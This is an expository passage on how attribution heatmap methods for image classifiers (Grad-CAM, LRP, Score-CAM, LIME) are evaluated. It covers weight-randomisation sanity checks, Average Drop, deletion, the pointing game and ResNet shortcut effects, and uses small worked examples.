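In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the comparison to seven networks and every depth, and found the same pattern. Integrated gradients and input times gradient improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM were poor except near the last layer.

The 2023 study added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network using fixed rules instead of ordinary gradients. LRP did well at all depths and was the best method overall, but its results depended heavily on the rules and their settings, and it needs the network's weights.

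Nishankar and colleagues found another case where a pixel-level method matched Grad-CAM. On a ResNet-50, they measured the share of each heatmap that fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM and VarGrad, which measures how much pixel gradients vary when noise is added to the image, both scored 58 per cent.

They also found that rankings transfer poorly between networks. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Seven of the eight networks were transformers or hybrids, so rankings may agree more across ordinary convolutional classifiers.

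### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like those of some explanation methods. They proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change in both tests.

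Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Passing doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is faithful, since Grad-CAM also highlights regions that a classifier can't use.

Wang and colleagues compared example heatmaps from a trained and an untrained network and reported that Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients, passed. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) used a numerical threshold instead. They randomised one layer at a time in five convolutional networks and compared heatmaps for 900 ImageNet images using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. A method passed if its average SSIM was 0.99 or lower.

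Every method, including LIME and Guided Backpropagation, passed on all five networks. The threshold is lenient, because people can hardly see a difference at an SSIM of 0.99. Sriram and Conati cite later work that found errors in the original implementation of Guided Backpropagation, which may explain why it failed in 2018. They treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Why passing proves little

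Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that heatmaps of pure random noise get nearly the best possible SSIM score in these tests, because two independent noise patterns have nothing in common. This may partly explain why LIME got a perfect 1.0 for sensitivity on ResNet-50, its highest score. LIME samples its altered images at random, so its heatmaps can differ between runs even if the network stays the same. Running LIME twice on the unchanged network would show how much of the difference comes from sampling.

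A faithful heatmap may also stay similar when the later layers' weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so the grass should stay dark in both heatmaps. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in tests that randomised weights, but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in tests that hid parts of the image.

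The choice of which weights to randomise matters for methods that use one layer. If we swap the two weights in the tail of the bird network, the log-odds of bird against fish become −0.5·a1 + 2·a2. The activation maps stay the same, but water now supports "bird" and the beak counts against it.

| Heatmap for "bird" | Original tail | Swapped tail |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
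| Score-CAM, rise in probability | (1.52, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.76, 0.76) |
| Score-CAM, rise in probability, then softmax | (2.49, 0, 0.75, 0.75) | (1.51, 0, 1.25, 1.25) |

Eigen-CAM can't pass any test that randomises only the tail. It could pass a test that randomised the whole network, because the activations would change. Basic Score-CAM responds correctly, but with softmax across the channels, the beak stays brightest even though it has become evidence against "bird". In a layer with hundreds of channels, the softmax version is close to a plain average of the maps, so it would hardly change.

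Someone without the weights can't randomise them, but can check Score-CAM more simply by shuffling the class scores among the masks and rebuilding the heatmap. If the heatmap barely changes, nearly all of its structure comes from the activations.

Researchers still use randomisation, with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, includes the test as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings.

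### Scores that miss false highlights

Average Drop can't detect the error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, because keeping extra pixels that the classifier ignores doesn't change the class probability. In the two-beak example, a heatmap that marks both beaks and one that marks only the upper beak both have an Average Drop of zero.

A good Average Drop is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest class score, so it directly optimises nearly the same quantity that Average Drop measures. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it to achieve a low Average Drop on their network, its heatmaps highlighted the unseen strip more than Grad-CAM's did.

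Deletion detects this error better, because removing a pixel the classifier ignores uses up a step without lowering the class probability. If a heatmap makes the lower beak slightly brighter than the upper one, deletion removes the lower beak first and p(bird) stays at 0.881. The deletion area is then 0.64, compared with 0.55 for a heatmap that marks only the upper beak.

Deletion and insertion depend on how the network responds to images unlike its training data. Rao and colleagues note that a blacked-out patch can influence the output through its own shape and position. Binder and colleagues compare this problem to that of randomising weights, which uses an implausible network instead of an implausible image. Their own test replaces patches with blurred ones to stay closer to natural images. DiFull avoids the problem by cutting connections inside the network instead of hiding pixels, but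 this requires access to the network's internals.

### A target that is hard to miss

The pointing game doesn't need masked images, but it can be too easy. Nishankar and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a box around the object as the target. The boxes covered 59 per cent of the image on average, and choosing points at random scored 61 per cent. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 92 per cent, which leaves little room to separate them.

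On a Swin transformer, Grad-CAM's brightest point lay inside the box around the object in every image, but only 51 per cent of its heatmap lay within the object's exact outline. This casts doubt on earlier evidence for activation-only methods such as LaFAM, whose brightest point lay on the object in about 91 per cent of ImageNet photographs, where a random point might also have scored well.

Comparing a heatmap with an outline of the object, even an exact one, tests only whether the heatmap locates the object. A faithful heatmap therefore scores poorly if the classifier relies on the background.

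### Scores from different papers

Results from different papers are rarely comparable, even when they use the same measure. For example, published Average Drop figures for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 differ by more than the gaps many papers report between methods. Eshghi and colleagues attribute such problems to differences in the target layer, image size, thresholds, the values used to fill in removed pixels, and later processing of the heatmap.

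Small processing steps can matter as much as the method. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it. The exact map for the bird image, (2, 0, −0.25, −0.25), then becomes (2, 0, 0.25, 0.25), so the water counts as evidence for "bird". Binder and colleagues cite a study in which integrated gradients passed a randomisation test only when the signs were kept.

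Eshghi and colleagues propose that every paper include an "evaluation card" stating the network and layer, the score the heatmap explains, the scaling and thresholds, the number of passes, any outside segmentation tools and the measures used. They don't include what replaces removed pixels, although they identify this choice in their review as a source of disagreement. Reporting it would matter most for methods that mask the image, because the replacement can affect both the heatmap and its evaluation score.

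### Resolution against meaning

Someone who can read only one layer has to choose between the finer grid of an early layer and the more meaningful channels of a late one.

Using one weight for a whole channel is especially a problem in early layers. An edge channel responds to both the outline of a bird and the branches behind it. If only the bird's outline matters to the classification, no single weight can highlight it without also highlighting the branches. In a late layer, a channel may respond to feathers and ignore branches, so using one weight is less of a problem. This probably explains why Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM improve sharply near the last layer.

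Methods that handle each position separately work better on earlier layers. LayerCAM keeps the positive gradients at each position, and according to Eshghi and colleagues it can combine fine detail from shallow layers with class information from deep ones. It needs gradients and more than one layer. ReciproCAM needs neither, but it is slow on early layers.

The last convolutional layer is therefore the safest choice for most one-layer methods, but it gives the least complete explanation. Rao and colleagues describe everything before the chosen layer as preprocessing. A heatmap from the last layer explains how the classifier uses its final features, but not how it computes them from the pixels.

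### Shortcuts around the layer

The shortcuts in a ResNet make a layer harder to interpret as well as to edit. Each block adds the result of its convolutional branch to the input that the shortcut carries, so a layer inside the branch contains only part of what reaches the output.

Suppose the shortcut carries the beak map (4, 0, 0, 0) and the branch adds (0, 0, 0, 0.5). The block's output is then (4, 0, 0, 0.5). With the bird network's weights, the top left cell adds 2 to the log-odds of bird against fish and the bottom right cell adds 0.25. A heatmap made from the branch alone would be (0, 0, 0, 0.25). It would mark only the bottom right cell and miss the top left cell, which provides 89 per cent of the evidence.

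Binder and colleagues saw a related effect in a ResNet-34. When they randomised one layer in the branch of the last block, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals and the heatmaps changed little, because the shortcut carried most of the information past the randomised layer.

As with editing, using the output of the whole block solves this problem. But the sum doesn't show which path supplied an activation. A strong value in the last block may come from that block's own layers or from a much earlier block through the shortcuts. Separating these contributions would require activations from more than one layer.
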